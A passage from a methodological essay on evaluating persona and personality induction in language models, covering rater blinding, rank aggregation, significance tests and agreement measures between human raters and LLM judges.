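Only the two methods that change neurons produce these spellings. The researchers chose these 15 answers as illustrations, and none come from P², so the pattern may be weaker in the full set. But the researchers also describe slang and emojis as typical of IRIS and rare in the other methods. A rater working through dozens of sets could easily notice that one or two of the four answers tend to sound folksy. The spelling could distinguish IRIS and NPTI from the simple prompt, though not reliably from each other.

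Recognizing which method wrote an answer does no harm if the rater still reads each answer and judges it on its merits. But a rater who has decided that the folksy answers are the expressive ones may start ranking them near the top without reading to the end.

Researchers can safely remove formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points, which has little to do with personality. Slang is more difficult because it may be part of what makes an answer sound extraverted, which is what the raters are supposed to judge. Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite their research proposals in a uniform style, but this would be a bad idea for persona answers because it could also flatten the personality.

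To test how much a mark such as a dropped g affects the rankings, a researcher can restore the g's in the answers to 50 questions, show the original versions to half the raters and the edited versions to the other half, and compare the results. If IRIS and NPTI rank lower when "walkin'" becomes "walking", raters were responding to the spelling.

It also helps to test whether raters can identify the methods. This should happen after they finish ranking, because the test teaches them what to look for. Raters see a few labelled examples of each method, then pick the answer IRIS wrote from each of several new sets of four. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers in 100 sets, and the chance of getting 34 or more by luck is about 3%. A good score shows that raters can recognise the methods, but not that recognition affected their rankings.

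Asking raters for their reasons is useful too, even if their guesses are poor. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), readers guessed whether a person or an LLM had written each story. Many took grammatical errors as a sign of a human author, although the human stories were less likely to contain them. Readers in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) could not tell experts' text from LLMs', but were more likely to attribute longer passages to an AI. Such a mistaken belief can still bias a comparison if one method consistently produces longer answers.

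### Hiding the target trait

Raters who know that an answer should sound conscientious will look for signs of conscientiousness and may overlook anything else. In Wei and colleagues' example about overnight guests and a work deadline, the simple-prompt answer begins "Ugh, this sounds like a stressful situation!" and then mentions feeling anxious. A rater who knows the target will probably focus on the plans for tidying and working that follow. Someone asked to name the speaker's main trait without knowing the target might well choose neuroticism.

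Knowing the target probably affects scores more than rankings. All four answers in a set have the same target, so a generous reading can raise all their scores. It could still change their order, because a vague answer benefits more than a clear one when the reader already knows what it is supposed to show.

A researcher can easily hide just the pole by mixing answers from both poles and asking whether each one sounds introverted or extraverted, with "hard to say" as a third option. The LLM judge in the two PersonalityBench studies already rated both poles on one scale, but the human raters in the IRIS study knew the target pole.

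*PERSONA* made its test stricter by including answers that should not show the target trait. A quarter of its 200 answers came from the model with no steering, and another quarter from the model steered in the opposite direction. The raters could not see how each answer was produced, so anyone who found the trait in every answer would have stood out.

Hiding the trait itself takes more work, because raters then have to consider all five. Molchanova and colleagues had three people score each text on every trait.

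Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, hid whole personality profiles from LLM judges. One model turned the questionnaire results of 290 real people into character descriptions, and another told a life story in the voice of each character. A third model read only the story and filled in the personality questionnaire for its narrator. Its scores correlated with the real people's scores at 0.75 on average.

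In a separate test, models matched each story to one of five personality descriptions. Gemini had already removed all biographical details from the descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each chose correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Gemini reached 95%, probably because it had edited the descriptions itself, so whoever prepares the material shouldn't also take the test. Human raters could take a similar test by reading persona answers and choosing which of the ten Big Five poles the model was playing.

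### A validation with the intended pole hidden

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, hid from both the people and the LLM judge which pole of a trait, such as joyful or miserable, each answer was meant to show. They needed a large set of answers that clearly showed one pole or the other of several hundred traits, so that they could test whether traits are related to one another inside a language model in the same way as in people's impressions of fictional characters.

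The researchers produced the answers by telling Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to play a character known for the trait, and then describing a situation. GPT-4.1-mini read the situation and the answer and scored the answer from 0, for one pole, to 100, for the other. The researchers did not tell it which pole Qwen was supposed to show. They kept only answers that scored clearly on the intended side, below 30 or above 70.

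To check the filter, they drew 100 answers from ten randomly chosen traits. Each trait's sample roughly matched the judge's mix of kept, middling and reversed answers and included at least one reversed answer. Four annotators saw the situation, the answer and the words for the two poles, but not the intended pole or the judge's score. They chose one of the poles or "hard to say". The most common choice became the human verdict, and ties counted as "hard to say".

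| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement between two annotators | 76% |
| Agreement between the judge and the annotators | 73% |
| Answers in which the annotators saw a clear pole | 79% |
| Kept answers that showed the intended pole, according to the annotators | 79% |
| Kept answers that were hard to say | 15% |
| Kept answers that showed the opposite pole | 6% |
| Answers showing the intended pole that the filter kept | 82% |
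| Other answers that the filter kept | 37% |

The judge agreed with the annotators almost as often as they agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable first filter. But people did not see what the researchers intended in about one in five of the answers it kept. The published rates imply that the annotators saw the intended pole in just over 60 of the 100 answers and the opposite pole in about one in six. These figures are the author's calculation, and the rule about reversed answers may have raised the second one slightly. Annotators who had known the target might have accepted many of the answers that missed it.

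The check covered only ten of several hundred traits, and few of the full set correspond directly to a Big Five trait. The annotators were colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers. They saw the words for both poles of each trait, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed the trait unprompted. Big Five researchers could still copy the design with little effort, using 100 answers and four readers to estimate how often an extraverted persona sounds extraverted to someone who doesn't know that it should.

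## Turning rankings into results and measuring agreement

Once the raters have finished, the researchers open the key. They now have one ranking, such as "B, A, D, C", from each rater for each question. From these rankings they can calculate which method expresses the trait best and how far the raters agree. Raters may agree closely about individual answers even when no method is much better than the rest overall.

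### From rankings to method results

The usual summary is the mean rank. Wei and colleagues report how often IRIS came first, second, third and fourth, which gives:

mean rank = (1 × 0.354) + (2 × 0.264) + (3 × 0.230) + (4 × 0.152) = 2.18

A mean rank is hard to interpret without knowing the number of methods, since 2.18 is decent among four and excellent among ten. The average win rate avoids this problem. If there are k methods, the one in place r beats k − r of its k − 1 rivals, so over all rankings:

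average win rate = (k − mean rank) ÷ (k − 1)

For IRIS, this is (4 − 2.18) ÷ 3, or 61%. The last column of the table will be explained shortly.

| Method | Mean rank | Average win rate (author's calculation) | Bradley–Terry strength (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 2.18 | 61% | 0.33 |
| P² | 2.42 | 53% | 0.08 |
| NPTI | 2.62 | 46% | −0.13 |
| Simple prompt | 2.78 | 41% | −0.28 |

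The 61% is an average over three rivals, so we can't tell from it how often IRIS beat P². IRIS beat P² in at least the 35% of rankings where IRIS came first and lost to it in at least the 29% where P² came first, so the published percentages are consistent with any win rate from 35% to 71%. Researchers who have the original rankings can count the wins directly, and they should publish the result for every pair of methods.

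The Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier for scoring texts, can estimate the missing figures. It assigns each method one strength, set so that the method's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For the IRIS table, it estimates that IRIS beats P² 56% of the time, NPTI 61% and the simple prompt 65%. These estimates assume that a single strength per method explains every comparison, which would be wrong if, say, IRIS did especially well against NPTI.

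When every rater ranks every method, the model adds little because it puts the methods in the same order as their mean ranks. It is more useful when a judge has compared only some of the pairs. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 LLMs judge one another's advice on personal conflicts, but compared every model only with one reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B. This saves a great deal of work, but a larger model from the same family came first, and the researchers suspect that the choice of reference helped it. Because the other models weren't compared with each other, the data can't show whether their order would hold in direct comparisons.

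Direct comparisons, where they exist, are a useful check on the model. Many papers publish strengths as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to compare research proposals from four systems. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the paper's own system had a novelty rating 494 points above its closest rival's, which implies a win rate of about 95%; the actual rate was 93%. On clarity, the ratings imply 32%, and the actual rate was 34%. In both cases, one strength per system was enough to predict the win rate to within about two percentage points.

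### Checking that the ranks add up

A ranking of k methods without ties uses each place from 1 to k once, so the mean ranks must add up to k(k + 1) ÷ 2, which is 10 for four methods and 15 for five. Readers can check this using only the published table. The IRIS ranks have the correct sum, and so do both sets of human ranks in *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026), which compared four ways of generating supportive replies to distressed Reddit users.

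The ranks published by Deng and colleagues add up to 13.15 instead of the 15 expected without ties, probably because tied answers shared the better place. If a rater puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last, the ranks under this rule are 1, 2, 2 and 4. They total 9 instead of 10. Each tied pair lowers the total by one, so the average ranking had 1.85 tied pairs out of ten. By trait, the shortfall ranges from 1.43 for neuroticism to 2.20 for agreeableness, where the judge also found little difference between the best four methods. If D got rank 3 instead of 4, the tie in this example would lower the total by two, so the same shortfall would mean fewer ties.

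When tied answers share the better place, every method looks better than it is. NPTI's mean rank of 2.27 would convert to a win rate of 68%, but the five methods' win rates would then average 59%. They must average 50%, because each win for one method is a loss for another. The remedy is to give tied answers the average of the places they occupy, as Demšar (2006) does in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. The ranks in the example then become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which add up to 10, and each tie counts as half a win.

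### How large a gap has to be

Methods of equal quality will still get slightly different mean ranks by chance. The Friedman test checks whether the differences as a whole are larger than chance would explain. With N independent rankings, its statistic is:

χ² = 12N ÷ (k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared mean ranks − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4)

For the IRIS table, this comes to about 0.12 × N. With four methods, a value above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so about 65 independent rankings would be enough to conclude that the methods differ, and the study almost certainly had more.

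The Friedman test doesn't show which methods differ. For that, Demšar describes the Nemenyi test, which calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap between two mean ranks that counts as significant:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ 6N)

The value of q increases with the number of methods compared, because testing more pairs makes a false positive more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, q is 2.569 for four methods and 2.728 for five.

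The number of rankings behind the IRIS table is unknown, so the next table shows the result for 178 rankings (the smallest number that fits the percentages), 300 (one per sample) and 1,500 (five per sample).

| Pair | Gap in mean rank | 178 rankings (0.35 needed) | 300 rankings (0.27 needed) | 1,500 rankings (0.12 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS and P² | 0.24 | no | no | yes |
| IRIS and NPTI | 0.44 | yes | yes | yes |
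| IRIS and simple prompt | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| P² and NPTI | 0.20 | no | no | yes |
| P² and simple prompt | 0.36 | borderline | yes | yes |
| NPTI and simple prompt | 0.16 | no | no | yes |

IRIS's lead over NPTI and the simple prompt therefore looks real regardless of how many independent rankings there are, but its lead over P², the best prompt-based method, looks real only if there are at least about 380.

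Testing only whether the new method beats its rivals takes three comparisons instead of six, so the test can be slightly less strict. This lowers q to 2.394 and the gap needed with 300 rankings to 0.25, but IRIS's lead over P² is still slightly too small.

The same formula shows how little separates the leaders in the 2024 study. Five people ranked answers to 200 questions, which makes 1,000 rankings at most. Even if all of these were independent, the critical difference would be about 0.19. NPTI led P² by 0.05 and fine-tuning by 0.10. (The ties make this calculation approximate, but they couldn't close a difference that large.)

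A more basic weakness of the Nemenyi test is that its result for two methods can depend on which other methods are ranked with them. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which methods A and B each beat the other on ten of 20 datasets. Three more methods are then added. On the first ten datasets, all three do better than A but worse than B. On the other ten, two of them beat both A and B, and the third loses to both. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5 places, and the test finds a significant difference between them, even though each still beats the other on ten datasets.

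They also warn that the common practice of testing a new method alongside weaker versions of it can enlarge its lead over an older rival. When the new method wins, its weaker versions may also finish above the rival and push it down several places, but when the rival wins, the new method drops only one place. IRIS and NPTI both work by changing neurons, so something similar could have widened the gap between IRIS and P², though the published table doesn't give enough information to tell.

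Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods in question. The sign test is the simplest. It counts how often each method beat the other, splits ties evenly, and calls the difference significant if the winner has at least:

N ÷ 2 + 0.98 × √N wins

With 300 rankings, IRIS would need 167 wins over P², or just under 56%. The Bradley–Terry estimate was 56%, so the result would be borderline significant, even before correcting for testing several pairs. Benavoli and colleagues generally prefer the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the size of each difference. This test suits a judge's scores better than rankings, because the number of places between two answers depends on which other answers fall between them.

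### When several raters rank the same question

All these formulas assume that the rankings are independent, but five rankings of the same four answers are not. If IRIS happened to write a poor answer to a question, all five raters will probably rank it low, and the researcher will have learned about only one bad answer.

A rough correction divides the number of rankings by a factor that depends on how closely the raters agree:

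effective number = (questions × raters) ÷ (1 + (raters − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same question. With 300 questions, five raters and r = 0.5, the 1,500 rankings carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. IRIS's lead over P² would still be significant at that correlation, but not at one above about 0.73. If the raters always agreed, the effective number of rankings would be 300, because the other four raters would add no information.

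Resampling, also called bootstrapping, handles this better because it doesn't need a value for r. For the gap between IRIS and P², the steps are:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from the 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five raters from the five in the same way.
3. Collect the chosen raters' rankings of the chosen questions and calculate the gap in mean rank.
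4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the range excludes zero, the lead probably isn't due to the particular questions or raters chosen. The result is less reliable for raters than for questions, because five people can't represent the variety of possible readers well. Resampling the questions alone would only show whether the same five people would prefer IRIS on new questions.

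In a study by Ma and colleagues, two people ranked proposals on ten topics by five criteria. The researchers took three pairs from each ranking, which gave 150 comparisons, and the two people gave exactly the same verdict on 44% of them. If the comparisons were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 36% to 52%. Resampling whole topics instead gave a range of 30% to 58%, nearly twice as wide. In effect, the 150 comparisons carried about as much information as 50 independent ones.

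Collecting one ranking from each of many people avoids the problem but usually means fewer rankings. In the study by Han and colleagues, 50 people ranked four replies to their own posts. If each person gave one ranking, the critical difference is 0.66. The new system's lead over the plain prompt, 0.92 in average rank, exceeds this, but its leads of 0.38 and 0.54 over the other two systems do not.

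### Agreement between two rankings

Suppose a person ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. To measure their agreement, we check whether they order each of the six pairs of answers the same way.

| Pair | Person prefers | Judge prefers | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | no |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | B | yes |
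| B and D | B | B | yes |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

Pairwise agreement is five out of six, or 83%. Kendall's tau expresses the same information on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (the average for random orders) to 1 (identical orders):

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

In this case tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so the 72.5% agreement that Wei and colleagues found in their pilot corresponds to a tau of 0.45. Both figures are correct, but 72.5% sounds much better, partly because random ordering would already give 50%.

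Some papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which compares the places each answer received. It is 0.80 for these two rankings, so a reader shouldn't compare one paper's Spearman correlation with another's tau.

Despite the high agreement, the person and the judge ranked different answers first. If the judge had swapped C and D instead of A and B, the pairwise agreement and tau would be the same, but the person and the judge would both have ranked A first. A researcher who plans to use the judge to pick the best answer should also report how often its first choice matches the person's. With four answers, they would match 25% of the time by chance.

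A single ranking is also weak evidence. One in six random orders of four answers would match a given ranking on at least five of the six pairs, so agreement figures are meaningful only as averages over many questions.

### Measures that correct for chance, severity and panel size

Researchers use other measures when raters choose labels, give scores, or work in groups of more than two.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

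kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label answers "extraverted" or "introverted", and each calls 90% of them extraverted. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. For comparisons without ties, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals tau. When ratings run from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

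The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for scores. An ordinary correlation ignores severity: if one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same score. The usual ICC for absolute agreement counts that difference against them. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers:

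ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between raters + leftover error)

A paper may report the ICC for one rater or for the average of the whole panel, and the panel figure is always higher if the raters agree at all. Han and colleagues report a panel ICC of 0.645 for their expert evaluation. If all five experts rated every reply, the figure for a single expert would be about 0.27. An LLM judge would have had little chance of agreeing closely with a single expert, whose scores were much less reliable than the panel's fairly reliable average.

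The ICC can also be low because the answers hardly differ. If nearly every answer deserves a 5, the few 4s are mostly error, and the ICC could be close to zero even though the raters almost always give the same score. This is a risk for the best induction methods, whose scores are close to the maximum.

Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of people who ranked the same answers. Suppose three raters give the orders ABCD, BACD and ABDC. Adding each answer's ranks gives totals of 4 for A, 5 for B, 10 for C and 11 for D. If the raters had no common view, the totals would all tend towards 7.5. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

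W = 12 × (sum of squared distances from the average total) ÷ (m² × (k³ − k))

With m = 3 raters and k = 4 answers, W is 12 × 37 ÷ 540 = 0.82. W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings give an average of 1 ÷ m, which is 0.33 for three raters and 0.2 for five. To remove the effect of panel size, a researcher can convert W to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters, (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1), which is 0.73 here.

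W can also measure how consistently the methods finish in the same order across questions. For the IRIS table, it is only about 0.04. In the pilot, two people ranking the same answers reached a tau of 0.45. If agreement in the main ranking was similar, the raters mostly agreed about which answers were good, but the good answers came from different methods on different questions. The small gaps in mean rank would then reflect this variation in the methods, and more careful raters wouldn't widen them much.

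### Comparing rankings with a judge's pairs or scores

When people and the judge have used different formats, the simplest way to compare them is to convert everything to pairwise verdicts:

- A full ranking of four answers gives six verdicts. Answers in the same place are tied.
- Scores give the same six verdicts, with equal scores as ties. For a low pole such as introverted, the researcher must first reverse the ratings if the judge rated extraversion.
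- Comparisons in both orders give one verdict per pair. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins, and if its choice changes with the order, the pair is a tie.

Ma and colleagues used this approach to compare human rankings with their judges' comparisons. It is better not to turn a judge's comparisons into a ranking first, because they may contain cycles, which no ranking can represent.

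Deciding how to treat ties is the hard part. The table compares four possible judges with a person who ranked the answers A, B, C, D without ties.

| Judge's verdict on A, B, C, D | Same, opposite, tied | Ties count as wrong | Ties count as half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranks them B, A, C, D | 5, 1, 0 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| scores 5, 5, 4, 2 | 5, 0, 1 | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| scores 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 0, 3 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
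| scores 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 6 | 0% | 50% | no result |

Leaving ties out makes the third judge look perfect, though it can only spot the one bad answer. Counting ties as wrong makes the last judge score below random guessing, though its only failure was not separating the answers. Giving ties half credit is the fairest single figure when only the judge could declare ties, because random guessing and constant ties both score 50%. That figure doesn't show how often the judge separates the answers, so the share of ties should be reported with it.

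When both sides can declare ties, the agreement measure should score a tie as right or wrong, like any other verdict. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on measures for testing automatic scoring systems, shows that the existing versions of Kendall's tau don't do this, because they give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. In its example, one system misjudges 1 of 15 pairs and another misjudges 6, but these versions score the first about the same as the second or lower.

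It also found that sorting a system's scores into a few broad bands could greatly raise its correlation. When every answer to a question falls into the same band, the correlation can't be calculated and the question is dropped, so the coarser scores are evaluated on a different set of questions. The same could happen with persona judges. A judge that gives all four answers a 5 whenever the choice is difficult would be tested only on the questions where it gave different scores. Researchers should therefore report how many questions they left out.

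The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the judges and the people gave the same verdict in 64% to 65% of comparisons, but they chose opposite winners in only 7% to 10%. In most disagreements, one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. One of the two people declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other person and both judges never declared ties in more than 17%. On clarity, the two people gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never chose opposite winners.

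The share of comparisons in which two evaluators don't pick opposite winners is useful as a secondary measure of agreement but poor as the main one, because it can be high when there is little real agreement. A judge that always declares a tie would score 100% against any other evaluator, and two evaluators who choose at random, each declaring a tie 20% of the time, would score 68%.

### Why methods can agree when answers don't

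Two evaluators can rank the methods in the same order while often disagreeing about individual answers. This is more likely with more questions. If a person and a judge each have a 56% chance of preferring method A on any question, then with 300 questions each has about a 2% chance of preferring method B on most of them. They will nearly always agree that A is better overall, even if their choices on individual questions are unrelated.

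Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the LLM judges' combined ranking of nine models correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking, even though judges and people agreed on only 51% to 54% of individual comparisons. People agreed with each other on only 52%.

A high correlation with the human ranking is weaker evidence of agreement when few items are ranked. Four methods form only six pairs, and one in 24 random orders would exactly match the human order. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a close match is much less likely to occur by chance.

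A judge can also agree with people on most questions and still pick the wrong method. Suppose people prefer method A on 52 questions out of 100. The judge agrees with them on 90, but on the other ten it always prefers method B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. The judge then prefers A on only 42 questions, making B look like the better method. Adding questions averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias, so it only makes the wrong result look more certain. Besides the agreement rate, a researcher should check whether the judge's disagreements with people tend to favour one method.

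### People as the yardstick

A judge that agrees with a person 75% of the time could be excellent or poor, depending on how often two people agree with each other. If people agree 95% of the time, the judge fails to detect something that people notice. If they agree 72.5% of the time, as in the pilot by Wei and colleagues, the judge agrees with a typical rater at least as often as another rater would.

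Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 100%. Suppose every pair has a better answer that a large panel would settle on, and each rater finds it with probability q, making mistakes independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters agree 72.5% of the time, q is about 84%, so a judge that always matched the large panel's verdict would agree with a single rater about 84% of the time. In this example, a judge's score can be read against 50% (guessing), 72.5% (as good as one rater) and 84% (as good as possible). The real limits will differ somewhat, because some pairs are harder than others and raters may make the same mistakes.

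The judge's agreement and the human raters' agreement must also be measured in the same way. Researchers often measure how often the judge agrees with a panel's majority verdict, then compare that with the average agreement between two individual raters. This favours the judge, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. Under the same assumptions, with five raters, a judge as good as one rater would match the majority about 81% of the time. It would seem to beat the 72.5% agreement between two raters by almost nine points.

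A fairer method leaves out one rater at a time and measures how well that rater and the judge each agree with the combined verdict of the other four. The researcher then averages each set of scores over all five raters. If the judge's average is at least as high as the raters' average, the judge can be used in place of an additional rater on that task. Resampling the questions gives a margin of error for the difference between the two averages.

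The rate of agreement between people should also be measured on the same answers the judge compared. Han and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on the preferred reply 74% of the time. They compared this with the 81% agreement between people that an earlier study found for general chatbot answers. People may agree more or less often about emotional support, so the seven-point shortfall is hard to interpret. An obviously weak method in the set will also raise everyone's agreement, as PAS did in the 2024 study.

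## What agreement rates have been found

In published studies, LLM judges and people have agreed on anywhere from about 54% of pairs of persona answers, barely better than guessing, to over 90%. The difficulty of the comparisons matters more than the strength of the judge. Some studies showed people answers that the judge had already scored far apart, while others showed them answers that even two people ranked differently. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, reached 93% agreement in one study, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 54% in another.

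### Pairs that the judge had already separated

Izawa and colleagues steered two models towards six personas and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly the answers showed each persona. To check this judge, they showed three people ten pairs of answers for each persona and asked which answer in each pair showed more of it. GPT-4.1-mini had given one answer in each pair more than 80 points out of 100 and the other between 10 and 30. Both answers had high coherency scores, so the raters couldn't just pick the one that made sense. The raters chose the answer with the higher persona score 92.8% of the time, ranging from 86.7% for the evil persona to 100% for the passionate one.

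*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge and nearly the same design to study how early in training a model can express four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Two raters compared texts that the judge had scored below 20 with texts it had scored above 70, and each rater agreed with the judge 91% of the time. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 86% to 87%. Nearly half of one rater's pairs were humorous, and weighting the four personas equally would raise that rater's agreement to 93%.

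Pairs this far apart are easy, and a short calculation shows how easy. Suppose the judge's scores and a reader's impressions both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r across all answers. If the judge's scores for two answers differ by g standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), the chance that the reader agrees about the order is:

agreement = Φ(r × g ÷ √(2 × (1 − r²)))

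Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a mediocre judge with an excellent one.

| Gap between the judge's two scores | Agreement if r = 0.6 | Agreement if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 55% | 64% |
| 1 standard deviation | 70% | 93% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 91% | over 99% |
| Pairs drawn at random | 70% | 86% |

The mediocre judge also reaches 91% when the gap is wide enough, so the results of both studies rule out a useless judge but not a mediocre one. They don't rule out an excellent judge either, since raters sometimes misread or misclick. A choice between two good induction methods falls in the top row of the table, where even the excellent judge is right less than two-thirds of the time. The 2024 rankings fit this pattern, since people agreed with the judge on every pair of methods with a larger gap and on fewer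 than half of the close pairs.

Extreme pairs are still an easy way to detect a judge that gets a trait wrong. They also suit studies that use the judge only for coarse decisions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used their judge partly to discard texts that scored below 50, and they warn that some of the finer differences they report may depend on the judge.

The figures for single personas are less certain than the totals. All three raters agreed with the judge on all ten passionate pairs, but a judge that agreed with the raters on only 74% of such pairs in the long run would still agree on all ten 5% of the time.

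High agreement can also come from superficial cues. Izawa and colleagues ran the same test for coherency, using pairs of one coherent and one incoherent answer. Agreement was 100% for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, but 80% for the evil persona and a defeatist one called "loser". They noticed that incoherent answers from the first group often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, so raters may have recognized them by their appearance. This formatting was less common with the other personas.

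Finer distinctions were harder for the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, the larger version of their judge, which motives an evil text showed, such as sadism or harm as a means to an end. It found 21 of the 28 motives that human annotation had identified and added three others. A persona study would face the same difficulty if its judge had to identify which facet of neuroticism an answer shows, rather than whether the answer sounds neurotic.

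### Ratings across the whole range

The average correlation of 0.91 in *PERSONA* covers answers of every strength, including weak and middling ones. For each of the ten Big Five poles, the researchers steered the model at four strengths on five questions, which gave 20 answers per pole. They averaged the three experts' ratings of each answer and correlated those averages with the judge's ratings. The 0.91 is the average of the ten poles' correlations, which ranged from 0.88 to 0.94.

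Much of this procedure is sound. The researchers did not average the answers before correlating, so the figure describes individual answers and not just methods. They also kept the poles apart. The model sounds dependable far more often than careless, and pooling all 200 answers would have raised the correlation because the judge's ratings reflected that general difference. The judge's average rating was 3.28 and the experts' was 3.29, so the judge was neither more lenient nor harsher than the experts overall.

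Averaging the experts' ratings raises the correlation, but *PERSONA* does not report how well the experts agreed with each other, so the size of the increase is unknown. If two experts' ratings correlated at 0.7, the judge's correlation with a single expert would be about 0.81.

The range of steering strengths also makes agreement easier. In a separate test on other questions, the same judge's average score for outgoing answers rose from 23 out of 100 at the lowest strength to 98 at the highest. A judge that noticed only roughly how strongly the researchers had steered the model would do well on such material. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores for the self-interested pole rose only from 5 to 21 in that test, and the judge's correlation with the experts was still 0.89.

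A correlation measured across a wide range of scores does not apply to a narrow range. If a researcher kept only strongly steered answers, and their scores varied a third as much, a standard correction for restricted range would turn 0.91 into about 0.59. The judge's errors would be the same size, but the differences it had to detect would be smaller. The best induction methods produce answers in such a narrow range.

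### Ordinary comparisons

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had one model play a customer with a Big Five trait while another helped to book a hotel or a restaurant. The booking model either knew the customer's trait, had instructions to adapt to whatever it noticed, or had no instructions about personality. Two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared pairs of dialogues from different conditions and chose the one that would have satisfied the customer more. The researchers did not select the pairs by the judges' scores.

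For the human check, the researchers drew 175 pairs of dialogues spread across the conditions, traits and models. Two online annotators judged each pair, in random order and without knowing the condition. Like the LLM judges, they could answer that the two dialogues were about the same.

| Ratings included | Judge and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| All, with ties | 59.0% | 47.4% |
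| Only those that name a winner | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| Only those that name a winner, on pairs where the two judges agree | 83.2% | not reported |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from ties. The annotators declared a tie in 22% of their ratings, but Gemma 4 did so on 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini on 7.4%. A judge that never declares a tie disagrees with every tied rating, so its agreement here could not exceed 78%.

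The judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. The published percentages are consistent with both annotators naming a winner on 109 pairs and choosing the same one on 71 of them. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with each other but not with a given judge on only seven or eight pairs. When the annotators agreed, each judge therefore matched them about nine times in ten. On the other 38 pairs, the annotators chose different winners, so a judge that named a winner had to agree with exactly one of them.

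Two people agreed 65.1% of the time, so by the formula in the previous section, any judge's agreement with one person is limited to about 77%. These judges reached 76.3%, so a better judge could have done only slightly better if that estimate is right. With only 109 pairs, however, the true limit could be anywhere from about 67% to 85%.

The study measured presumed satisfaction, as judged by observers rather than the customers. Someone deciding which assistant was more pleasant to deal with may weigh helpfulness, tone and clarity together. Which answer sounds more extraverted is a narrower question, so people might agree on it more often. Geng and colleagues asked people and an LLM judge which pole of a trait an answer showed, and found 73% agreement between people and the judge and 76% between people.

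### People who followed the judge's checklist

Clear criteria can remove some of this disagreement. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users tell a model to answer as a particular kind of expert, such as a cardiologist or a data scientist. For each answer, their judge, the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, marked every item on a task-specific checklist as pass, fail or not applicable. The share of passes determined a score from 1 to 5.

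Three annotators then followed the same procedure for 100 pairs of answers, without knowing which answer in each pair was written with the role and which without. They made 2,443 checklist decisions. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70 between the judge and the three annotators, and 0.62 between the annotators themselves. If half the items had passed, a kappa of 0.69 would mean that the judge and the annotator agreed on about 85% of them.

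Agreement with the judge varies widely between criteria, which the overall figures do not show. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest agreement between the judge and an individual annotator.

| Criterion | Kappa for checklist items | Correlation of 1–5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Embodies the assigned role's outlook and experience | 0.77–0.83 | 0.87–0.91 |
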